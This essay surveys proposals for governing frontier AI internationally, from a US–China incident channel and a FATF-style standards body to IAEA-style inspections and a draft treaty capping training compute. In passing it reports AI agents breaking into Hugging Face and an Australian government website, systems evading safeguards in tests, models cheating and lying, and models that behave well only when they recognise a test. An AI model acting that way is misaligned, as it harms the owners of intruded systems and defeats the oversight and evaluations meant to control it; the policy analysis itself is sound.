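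Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the interests it is supposed to restrain. Large AI developers might welcome a global regulator because a company with thousands of staff can comply with testing rules that would put a small competitor out of business. At the Council meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for common testing standards and stronger verification, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Their requests may be sincere and still favour their companies. However, Altman also said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

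National governments are exposed to the same pressure. The day after that meeting, Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology executives attended a White House dinner for Trump and Xi Jinping. The dinner shows that companies can get close to the people who make the rules without going through a UN agency, though it does not prove that companies write the rules.

Capture by rival states is a harder problem for a global body. If decisions need consensus, no bloc can control the body, but any member can block its decisions. If a majority can decide, the leading AI powers risk being outvoted on matters affecting their own industries and will probably stay out.

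### Frozen rules and delayed benefits

Kratsios told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." Treaties take years to negotiate, and governments usually have to ratify any amendment. A 2023 treaty that defined dangerous AI by the features of that year's models would soon have become outdated. The Stimson Center, a US think tank, pointed out in *AI on the Agenda* that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams.

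Governments can avoid some of this by leaving the details out of the treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, they can tighten the schedules for chemicals already on its lists without a new ratification. Uncertainty is also a reason to find out more, so it is inconsistent to cite it while opposing the scientific panel. And if ignorance rules out international regulation, it should count equally against regulation by Congress.

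Some rules would indeed delay benefits. A mandatory pause on frontier models would postpone whatever those models would have discovered, and patients would be among those harmed. For poorer countries, the main obstacles to benefiting from AI are gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The World Bank estimated in August that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they act quickly on them, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). An inspectorate for a handful of frontier developers would not affect any of those gaps. Separate national rules can also cause delays, because a company has to satisfy each regulator in turn.

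### Doubts that an agency could work

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Russia's foreign ministry, raised a more practical objection in October. He told the Russian news site Lenta.ru that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because verifying compliance would be technically almost impossible. Like the advisory body, he pointed to AI's mix of civilian and military uses. He added that governments and companies may keep advanced work secret, that the number of users is enormous, and that developers can build the software into countless other systems.

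His objection, like the contrast with uranium, is stronger for finished models than for the training of frontier models. He was also responding to calls for a comprehensive ban, which would be much harder to verify than a duty to report accidents.

The easy spread of AI also weakens national rules. Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into, defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions, its co-founder Clément Delangue told the Council. An attacker could also turn to a less restricted foreign model, and no national legislature can prevent that alone.

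### National rules, shared practice and narrow agreements

Kratsios proposed that, instead of creating a global body, governments develop their own expertise and institutions and use international meetings to share best practices. A country that learns how to test a model can decide for itself whether to allow it. The White House also presents American exports as a route to independence. In *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), it offered allies "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies". A ministry that runs a model on its own computers controls that copy, but it may still depend on an American supplier for the next model.

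The last part of this approach is narrow agreements on dangers that rivals share. Amodei, who wants more international governance than Kratsios does, suggested starting with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which he thought every country could support. The leading powers can also make such agreements between themselves. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the United States and China to open a dialogue like the one between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*.

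The Cold War is the best evidence for this approach. The United States and the Soviet Union policed their arms control treaties without an independent agency, so two rivals can achieve a lot without a global body if each can check the other's compliance.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington on 24 September 2026, during Xi's state visit. Their governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both as item seven. The White House wording, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is nearly identical but has "SI" where the Chinese text has "AI". The two militaries are to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication.

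The announcements lack most of what would make the channel dependable. They do not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or provide a way to check whether a government has withheld something. Before the summit, the two sides had discussed notifying each other of incidents serious enough to affect national security, which would exclude many smaller failures. Trump also set limits on openness, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

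In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described something more ambitious. He said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and were establishing a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. The two countries were therefore still setting up the channel almost seven weeks after the summit.

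Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to two principles: humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xinhua's version, in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is vaguer, saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. No written statement from the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

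Even a telephone line alone has some value. If AI agents from one country attacked the other's power grid, a quick call could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an act of war. But the call would not make the agents safer, and it depends on a government admitting a failure to its main rival. Neither government would have to tell anyone else about the incident.

### The reply from states without frontier developers

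Australia's own laws give it little protection from AI developed abroad. On the day of the Council meeting, its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and reached non-public files. Australia's parliament can punish intrusions and regulate what companies sell there, but it can't order safety tests in a San Francisco laboratory, and the US–China channel gives Australia no right to a warning. Kratsios's advice to legislate for one's own people works best for countries where the developers are based.

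Poorer states made a similar complaint. Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Council that developing countries should not merely receive standards they had little part in shaping. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned of dependence on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere". In November Pakistan's representative asked that all UN members take part in developing such technologies, according to News' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026). Pakistan has nuclear weapons, so the demand to take part does not come only from weak states.

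Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global* that the existing patchwork of rules can create and worsen harm across borders. A gap between two national laws can leave a victim in one country with nobody to hold responsible in the other. Sharing best practices would not close that gap, because a government can understand a foreign model and still have no authority over the company that made it.

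These complaints do not show that a UN agency would protect Belize or Australia. The United States and China could stay out of it, and neither signed the September call to explore a new institution. But national sovereignty gives a state without frontier developers much less than it gives the United States. Such a state's clearest leverage is deciding what foreign companies may sell in its market, and companies can easily abandon a small market.

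## The case for a standards body backed by access to markets

A company would struggle to give up the EU, India, Japan and South Korea at the same time. In a December 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed a way for countries to use that leverage together. They would set up a standards body to write common safety rules and judge whether governments apply them, but it would not inspect companies itself. Countries that pass would trade AI technology with one another and could refuse to trade it with countries that fail.

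Such a body would have more power than the UN's scientific panel and less than an agency with inspectors. Trager sees little hope at present that the United States and China will sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, and he proposes the standards body as something governments could realistically set up in the meantime.

### Trager's proposal

Leaders or ministers would found the body with a declaration, without waiting for a treaty. Members would then agree on standards and write them into their own laws. Under Trager's sample standards, a government would have to ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and make its companies accept monitoring and safety evaluations by third parties. It would also have to ensure that recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops the next generation of AI with little human involvement, happens only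 under strict oversight and that people can stop it.

Checking whether a country has adopted a standard is easy because laws are public. The body's staff could find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents by reading its statutes and executive orders, without visiting any companies. Checking what companies do is harder. For that, Trager would rely on cloud companies, which could look for violations on their servers and report them, much as banks report suspicious payments. If every member country required this, a cloud company would have less reason to fear losing customers to rivals that don't check.

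Members could refuse to import AI products whose supply chains run through poorly regulated countries. They could also withhold advanced chips, cloud services and the most capable models from those countries. Several members would have specific goods they could withhold. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and Germany makes their optics. South Korea makes memory, and Japan and Taiwan supply materials for chipmaking. Countries that met the standards would get easier access to models, computing power and trade deals.

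The idea goes back to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), in which Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues called it jurisdictional certification. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, meaning places with their own laws, rather than firms or AI projects. They also suggested that a country might have to apply the import and export restrictions itself to earn a certificate. Suppose Japan's certificate depended on keeping chipmaking materials away from uncertified countries. A Japanese supplier that accepted a large order from one of them would endanger every other Japanese firm's access to members' markets, so the Japanese government would have a strong reason to stop the sale. Without that condition, each member would be tempted to let the others bear the cost of refusing trade.

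As its title indicates, the 2023 paper covered civilian AI. Armed forces' own systems were outside the plan.

### How the financial and aviation bodies work

A short paragraph in the declaration from a 1989 G7 summit created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The FATF has since grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, according to Trager. The standards are 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. For example, banks must know who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. Each country puts the recommendations into its own law.

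Officials from other governments then review the country. They grade its laws against each recommendation and, separately, judge how well the system works, because a country can pass a good law and never prosecute anyone under it. The reviewers visit the country to interview regulators, prosecutors and bankers, but they don't audit the banks. The members discuss the report, and the FATF publishes it.

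A country with serious weaknesses normally gets about a year to deal with them. If the country makes too little progress, the FATF can put it on the "grey list" and agree an action plan with deadlines. The "black list" is for the worst cases, and North Korea and Iran have been on it for years. Members must apply extra scrutiny to transactions with blacklisted countries.

Private companies supply much of the pressure. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can face billions of dollars in fines and lose the relationships with other banks that it needs to clear payments in dollars. Many banks therefore stop doing business with a blacklisted country, and even grey-listing makes finance more expensive, though economists disagree about how much.

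A 1944 treaty, the Chicago Convention, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which nearly every country has joined. ICAO sets standards for pilots' licences, the airworthiness of aircraft, accident investigation and much else. A government that departs from a standard has to notify ICAO. Since the late 1990s ICAO has also run mandatory audits to check whether each government has the laws, staff and procedures to oversee its airlines. If auditors find a dangerous gap and the government doesn't fix it promptly, ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern".

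ICAO cannot ground an aircraft. But under the Convention, states have to recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and crew licences only if the issuing state applies at least ICAO's minimum standards. Each state also controls its own airspace. So the United States grades foreign aviation authorities, and the EU publishes a list of airlines banned from its airspace.

Thailand went through the whole process. ICAO red-flagged it in June 2015, and that December the United States downgraded it, which stopped Thai airlines from adding new services to American airports. ICAO lifted the flag in 2017, after Thailand had reformed its regulator and re-examined its airlines. But each government made its own judgement, and the United States, the strictest, did not restore the top rating until 2025, almost ten years after the downgrade.

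### A developer that skips a test

Suppose that Ruritania, an imaginary country, has joined an AI standards body. Under its standard, governments must require independent tests for biological and cyber risks before a company releases any model above a certain size. Ruritania has passed a law requiring these tests. A Ruritanian developer trains a large model on rented chips in Norway and releases it without the tests.

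The Norwegian cloud company is probably the first to notice. It can see that the developer used enough computing power to cross the threshold, so it reports the job to Norway's regulator, which finds no test report and contacts its counterpart in Ruritania. A whistleblower or a careful customer might also raise the alarm. If the developer owned its data centre, as some of the largest AI companies do, there would be no separate cloud company to report the job, and the evidence would have to come from somewhere else.

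Ruritania's own regulator judges the company. If it orders the tests, fines the developer and takes the model off the market until the results are in, the standards body has little reason to object. Other members ask for a review only if the regulator does nothing, perhaps because the developer is the country's largest exporter. Trager does not specify much of the procedure, but if the body followed FATF practice, regulators from several countries would question officials in Ruritania, write a report, give the government a chance to reply and submit the report to all the members.

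The listing names the country and its failings. It might record that Ruritania requires tests but has never penalised a company for skipping them, and that its regulator has no power to withdraw a model. It would also set out what the government has promised to change and by when.

If Ruritania were on the grey list, its buyers would wait longer and pay more for advanced chips, because sellers abroad would ask who would use them and for what. A hospital in Japan that uses a Ruritanian model would need extra evidence of safety, and might decide a competitor's product was less trouble. If Ruritania still did nothing and was moved to the black list, members would refuse export licences for chips and stop their cloud companies from serving its developers. These measures would also hurt Ruritanian companies that had done all their tests, which is unfair to them but gives them a reason to lobby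 their government to act.

To get off the list, Ruritania changes its law, has the model tested and shows that its regulator now penalises violations. Reviewers visit to confirm this, and the members vote to remove Ruritania from the list. The process could easily take two years. Meanwhile, people keep using the untested model, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall the copies.

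### What Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, Altman said that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies shouldn't train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control. He asked for common standards covering capability tests, risk assessment and human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He said the standards should not lock in the leading companies and should suit developers of both open and closed models.

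According to Xinhua, Amodei proposed that states start with narrow agreements, such as the ban on AI-developed biological weapons. He also proposed that they build evaluation and verification systems, to assess what frontier models can do and to check that other states keep their commitments. His third proposal was that they adopt common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying one another of incidents that affect global security.

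Common tests and incident reporting fit Trager's plan well, since a standards body needs both. Amodei's verification systems go further, because a country's laws don't show what its models can do. Neither executive's list, as Xinhua reported it, included refusing to trade with countries that fall short. Altman had come closer to that in July, when he proposed a US-led forum that "makes the technology available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). But the United States, as the leading supplier, would have great influence over who qualifies, whereas Trager's body would judge it too.

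OpenAI's detailed plan, published two days before the Council met, is milder. Governments would decide whether and how to put the standards into law, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reported that OpenAI said the standards would not automatically create licensing or mandatory reviews before release. A government could therefore take part without requiring anything of its companies.

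OpenAI and Anthropic have both backed binding rules in the United States. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements. Amodei's plan borrows from the US aviation regulator, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. Under the plan, independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks, and the government could block releases and fine companies a share of their revenue. A country with such a law would meet most of the requirements in Trager's sample standards.

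### Would the main suppliers join?

The most serious doubt is whether the threat to withhold technology would work without the countries that have most of it. Without the United States and China, the members would hold only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. If an American or Chinese company would sell Ruritania whatever the members refused to sell, being on the list would do Ruritania little harm.

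The United States and China have different reasons to stay out. According to Chatham House, a British think tank, the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by international agreement because it can regulate them itself, while China can't accept outsiders examining confidential model weights and training processes. Trager's design answers the Chinese concern better than the American one. Reviewers who read laws and interview regulators don't need to see a model's weights, and a Chinese institute could do the third-party testing. The American objection is political. Congress would still write American law, as the White House insists it must, but foreign officials would assess that law and other countries could act on their findings.

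Trager expects the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do, because membership would make it easier to sell American and Chinese technology abroad. He would give each a permanent seat in a core group that decides by consensus, but would not exempt either from the standards. If decisions need consensus, though, either country could block its own listing. The members could exclude the country under review from the vote. That would make the judgements more credible but give both countries less reason to join. The FATF has a similar difficulty. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States their lowest rating for its rules on who really owns companies, but the country never appeared on the grey list.

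Trager thinks the body would be worth having even if the United States and China didn't join, because their companies would have to meet its standards to keep their customers in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf states. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr want middle powers to use the same leverage by opening their combined markets only to companies that accept testing before deployment and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

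Tying market access to standards could work for products, since large companies often prefer to build one version for every market. Cutting off supplies would be much harder. South Korean memory makers and Taiwanese chipmakers earn a lot from American customers, and both places depend on the United States for their defence. It is hard to imagine either place refusing to supply American AI companies because a committee had found fault with American law.

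Restricting market access also does nothing about a model that a company never sells. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, so no importer could have refused them. Under Trager's standards, member governments would have to regulate development as well as sales, but that doesn't help if the developer's country hasn't joined.

### Standards without settled science

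An aviation auditor can check whether an airline inspects its engines on schedule, and engineers broadly agree on what the inspection should find. AI has no equivalent agreement. Standards organisations had published 117 AI standards by mid-2024, up from 3 in 2018, but the UN AI Advisory Body found that the standards had no common language and that routine terms such as "safety" and "transparency" lacked agreed definitions. According to The Korea Times' opinion article *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model calls for extra caution, but there is no common benchmark for these thresholds.

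Defenders can point out that aviation didn't start with settled science either. Governments signed the Chicago Convention before jet airliners carried paying passengers. A decade later, two Comet jets broke up in flight because engineers had underestimated how much repeated pressurisation weakens a metal cabin. Investigators worked out the cause, and manufacturers changed how they built aircraft. Shared rules for investigating accidents are useful when nobody yet knows what will go wrong.

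Many of the standards Trager suggests don't require a scientific theory of safe AI. Legislators don't need to settle how to measure alignment before they require incident reports, access for outside testers and a working way to halt automated research. But countries could then earn certificates for procedures that don't make anyone safer. If an independent test fails to detect that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, every developer can pass it and every government can report full compliance. The FATF's separate grades for effectiveness reduce a similar problem, but its reviewers can count convictions and confiscated money. A reviewer of AI safety would have much less to go on when a country reports no accidents.

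### Slow reviews

The FATF took roughly a decade to complete its last full round of country reviews and has planned a six-year cycle for the current one. After a country passes its review, several generations of AI models could be released before the next review.

Trager answers that the standards can change quickly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks. But governments then had to write those rules into law, and reviewers had to visit one country after another to see whether the rules worked. An AI body could speed this up by reading new laws as soon as they appear, which takes days, and by opening a review whenever an incident or a report from a cloud company suggests a problem. Establishing that a regulator is failing would still be slow, because the evidence is a pattern of cases and the accused government must have a chance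 to reply.

Trager accepts that, without on-site inspections and ways to trace chips, his plan couldn't provide checks as strong as those on nuclear weapons or stop a secret government programme. He hopes the plan would prepare the ground for them, partly through a global register of computing power, and that a treaty organisation could follow.

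## The case for an agency with inspectors, on the model of the IAEA

A government can pass every law a standards body recommends and still run a secret AI programme in a military data centre. Finding it requires inspectors with the right to enter the site.

Inspection also helps governments that keep their word. If the United States and China each promised to hold back some kind of AI development, neither would want to be the only one doing so. The other country's laws would not reassure either government much, but a report from inspectors who had been inside its data centres might. Many supporters of an agency, who usually model it on the IAEA, see this as the main attraction, because rivals can hold back if they can see that the other side is doing the same.

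### How nuclear and chemical inspectors work

The IAEA dates from 1957, but most of its inspections rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the IAEA check, in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. According to the UN AI Advisory Body, 182 states have signed comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all the nuclear material in a country.

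The five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 made no such promise. They are also the five with a veto in the Security Council, and inspectors see only the civilian sites they offer. So the IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to start with the two countries that have most of the frontier models.

A state that joins the system sends the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and the designs of every facility that handles it. Inspectors then visit to check the list against the stocks and the designs against the buildings. From then on, the state keeps its own accounts and the IAEA audits them.

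The accounts resemble those of a warehouse. Operators record everything that enters or leaves an area, and about once a year they measure what is there. The gap between the books and the measurement is the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If it measures only 109 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. The missing plutonium may not have been stolen, since instruments have errors and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. Inspectors check whether the gap is larger than these causes can explain.

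Inspectors also need to know how large a loss would be dangerous. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. The deadlines for noticing a loss depend on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The goal is one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

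Accounting for nuclear material works badly at very large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants therefore rely more on cameras, seals and a constant presence. Nuclear material is still far easier to count than anything in AI, where the nearest equivalent researchers have proposed is computing power.

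On a routine visit, inspectors count fuel assemblies, check serial numbers against the records and use radiation detectors to test whether a container's contents match its label. They replace tamper-evident seals, collect recordings from their cameras and take samples for analysis at the IAEA's laboratories near Vienna. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, because particles too small to see can show how far a plant has enriched its uranium. In January 2023 such samples from Iran's underground plant at Fordow contained particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared enrichment to only 60%. Iran said unintended fluctuations had caused the higher level.

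All of these checks start from what the state has declared, and a state with a secret plant won't declare it. Most states have therefore accepted an Additional Protocol. Under it, they tell the IAEA about more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment, and inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

When inspectors find a discrepancy, they first ask the state to explain it. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the IAEA's director general reports to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board can find a state in non-compliance by majority vote, with no vetoes. It did so against Iran in June 2025 by 19 votes to 3, with Russia and China among those opposed. The Board can cut off technical help, call on the state to remedy the breach, and report the case to the Security Council, where permanent members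 can veto any sanctions.

The IAEA's inspection system is fairly cheap. The agency's regular budget in the mid-2020s was somewhat over €400 million a year, and verification took more than a third of that. The IAEA made about 3,000 verification visits a year and kept track of over 200,000 significant quantities of nuclear material at more than 1,300 sites. The verification budget would have bought only several thousand of the specialised chips that large AI companies install by the hundred thousand.

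The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a closer model for AI in one respect, because many of the places it inspects are private factories that make ordinary products. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into lists by risk, and governments must declare plants that produce more than a set amount. The amount is 30 tonnes a year for phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics and armies used as a poison gas in the First World War. OPCW inspectors visit a selection of declared plants at a few days' notice, and in the years before the Covid-19 pandemic they made 241 of these routine inspections a year. The convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse, though it may cover equipment or close off some rooms to protect unrelated secrets.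 The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because governments fear retaliation, or that an inspection that finds nothing would clear a guilty state.

### Six powers for an AI agency

In its 2024 report, the UN AI Advisory Body listed six things an AI agency could do if states ever decided to create one. It did not say how many people the agency would need, what they would have to see, or which laws would have to give them access. These requirements differ a great deal among the six.

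The lightest task is to develop and promote safety standards. A few dozen engineers, test designers and lawyers could do that from published research and whatever information companies volunteered. Binding standards would need a treaty, but voluntary ones would not, and the IAEA's own safety standards for reactors are mostly voluntary. The advisory body mentioned the restrictions that biologists accepted in 1975, which matched the containment of gene-splicing experiments to their estimated risk and essentially ruled out experiments that nobody could be sure of containing.

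Another power is to monitor AI systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights or humanitarian law. The agency would need a lot of computing power and researchers good enough to test frontier models, whom it would have to hire in competition with the companies that build them. These researchers would need access to models before release, and probably also to cloud companies' records of large training runs. A treaty would have to oblige governments to make their companies provide this access. Humanitarian law governs the conduct of war, so this power would also cover military systems, such as software that picks targets. Armed forces rarely let outsiders test their weapons, and many states would join only if they could exempt military AI.

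Receiving reports of incidents and misuse takes little more than a duty desk, provided that states have agreed to send them. Investigation is harder. After the OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government website, for example, an investigator would have wanted the server logs in Australia and the agent's records in California before anybody deleted either. The agency would need forensic engineers who could travel at once and a right of access in both countries. If it also reported on serious breaches, its staff would need protection from governments that dislike the findings and pay part of the budget.

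Verifying compliance with international obligations comes closest to what the IAEA does, and it would cost the most. The agency would need inspectors at data centres, specialists in chips and cryptography, a list of declared sites and some right to visit undeclared ones. A treaty would have to give the inspectors access. It would also have to set a rule for them to check, because there is not yet a binding international limit on training AI models.

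The agency could also coordinate accountability, emergency responses and remedies for harm. For emergencies it would need a centre staffed around the clock and a contact in each country who can isolate a network or order a company to shut down a model. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by that September governments had agreed on a convention that obliges them to notify the IAEA and affected countries of nuclear accidents that could cross borders. That convention is a good precedent, and an AI version would not need inspectors. Remedies are harder, because a victim in one country could collect compensation from a company in another only if both countries had accepted common rules on liability.

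The last power, to promote cooperation on peaceful uses of AI, requires trainers, money and computing power, but no intrusion. An agency would need it because most states want training and access to AI more than they want inspections. The advisory body suggested that, as part of the bargain, states could pool resources for AI research and share the benefits, as at CERN. Such sharing may be hard to arrange. Governments had hoped that the IAEA would hold a common stock of nuclear fuel for peaceful use, but in its early years suppliers mostly preferred to deal directly with their customers. The United States, which already offers its AI systems to allies on its own terms, might well prefer the same.

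The six powers do not include enforcement, although the advisory body had earlier named it among the powers that a stronger institution might need. An agency with only these six could establish that a state had broken a rule and say so publicly, but it would then have to wait for its members to act, much as the IAEA does.

### Who is asking for an agency

On 21 September 2026, the day before Donald Trump's speech to the General Assembly, Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The signatories cited AI systems that had evaded safeguards during tests and broken into real-world systems. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating" an institution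 that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

This could lead to an agency like the IAEA, but the wording does not commit anybody to one. To "enable verification" might mean sending inspectors, or only approving the methods that national institutes use. The leaders did not mention penalties. An institution that met their three conditions could look a lot like Robert Trager's standards body plus an emergency meeting.

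Leaders or ministers of 20 countries signed the call, as did Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Türkiye, South Africa, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan also signed, two months after joining China's new AI organisation in Shanghai, so a government evidently can support both. At publication, the list included none of the five permanent members of the Security Council, nor Japan, India or South Korea. According to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, the presidents of Finland and France, Alexander Stubb and Emmanuel Macron, both pressed for stronger controls at the UN that week, but France had not signed. Most of the companies that an agency would inspect are based in the two countries least likely to be bound by the call.

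Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) had made a similar argument four days earlier in TIME magazine, in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*. They pointed out that the world had governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and argued that it must now do the same for AI. Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the OPCW, so he has experience getting inspectors into private factories. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief, has also chaired The Elders, a group of former leaders. The group called for an international AI safety body in May 2023, and she repeated the call in 2024 because companies' and governments' commitments were still voluntary. In another Elders statement, she compared the arrival of advanced AI with the start of the nuclear age in 1945.

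The comparison has also come up in the race to succeed António Guterres as Secretary-General. In mid-September one candidate called for regulating AI the way the world regulates nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Olara Otunnu, a former Ugandan ambassador to the UN, proposed much less than an inspectorate. He promised a special body to oversee the UN's own work on AI and perhaps create frameworks for safety and governance, according to TASS's *UN secretary-general candidate proposes creating special body on AI*.

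Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA and is a candidate for UN Secretary-General, has argued against copying his own agency. He told a debate in July that "the diffuse way in which models are developed" makes an IAEA for AI difficult, as Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race* reported. He wanted a platform where governments and others would write rules of behaviour together. He was courting votes from governments that dislike regulation, but he also knows from experience how much his inspectors depend on having a scarce physical substance to track. His objection, like the advisory body's contrast between AI and uranium, is weaker against controls on training the largest models.

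The UN had not chosen its next Secretary-General by early December. The Security Council must agree on a name before the General Assembly can appoint anyone, and its tenth secret straw poll, on 30 November, did not produce one. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 votes in favour and 4 against, but two of the four came from permanent members, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*. Grossi had 7 in favour and 8 against, including three permanent members. Guterres's term ends on 31 December. In late November he asked member states to work out, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight, according to Știrile ProTV's *Secretarul ONU*. He suggested starting with common safety measures, a system of evaluation and minimum requirements for independent control, and said he would urge his successor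 to see that real regulation followed. The next Secretary-General can press for such a framework but cannot create an agency.

### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

Some campaigners think inspecting AI development is not enough and that governments should stop the most dangerous kind. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act before "another warning shot". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risks, asked every country to license frontier systems before companies develop them and again before release, and to halt recursive self-improvement. States can do everything on his list under their own laws, so a person can want very strict rules without wanting an international agency.

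The most detailed plan for an international ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they want to postpone it, potentially for decades, until somebody can build it safely.

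The researchers point out that nobody knows how to give an AI system a particular goal by adjusting its internal numbers, and that current models already cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. They note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, a risk that governments would not accept from nuclear power or any other industry. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore propose a treaty that aims to cover every country.

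The central limit is on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and could use only approved methods. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so both would have exceeded it. People could keep using existing models.

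To enforce the limit, the treaty's authorities would need to know where the chips are. The draft bans any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The cap makes sense because a hidden cluster that small would struggle to break the ban on large training runs, though it could break the monitoring rule for smaller ones. Running at half their rated speed, 16 H100s can do roughly 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would reach the lower training threshold in about two weeks but would need around four years to reach the upper one.

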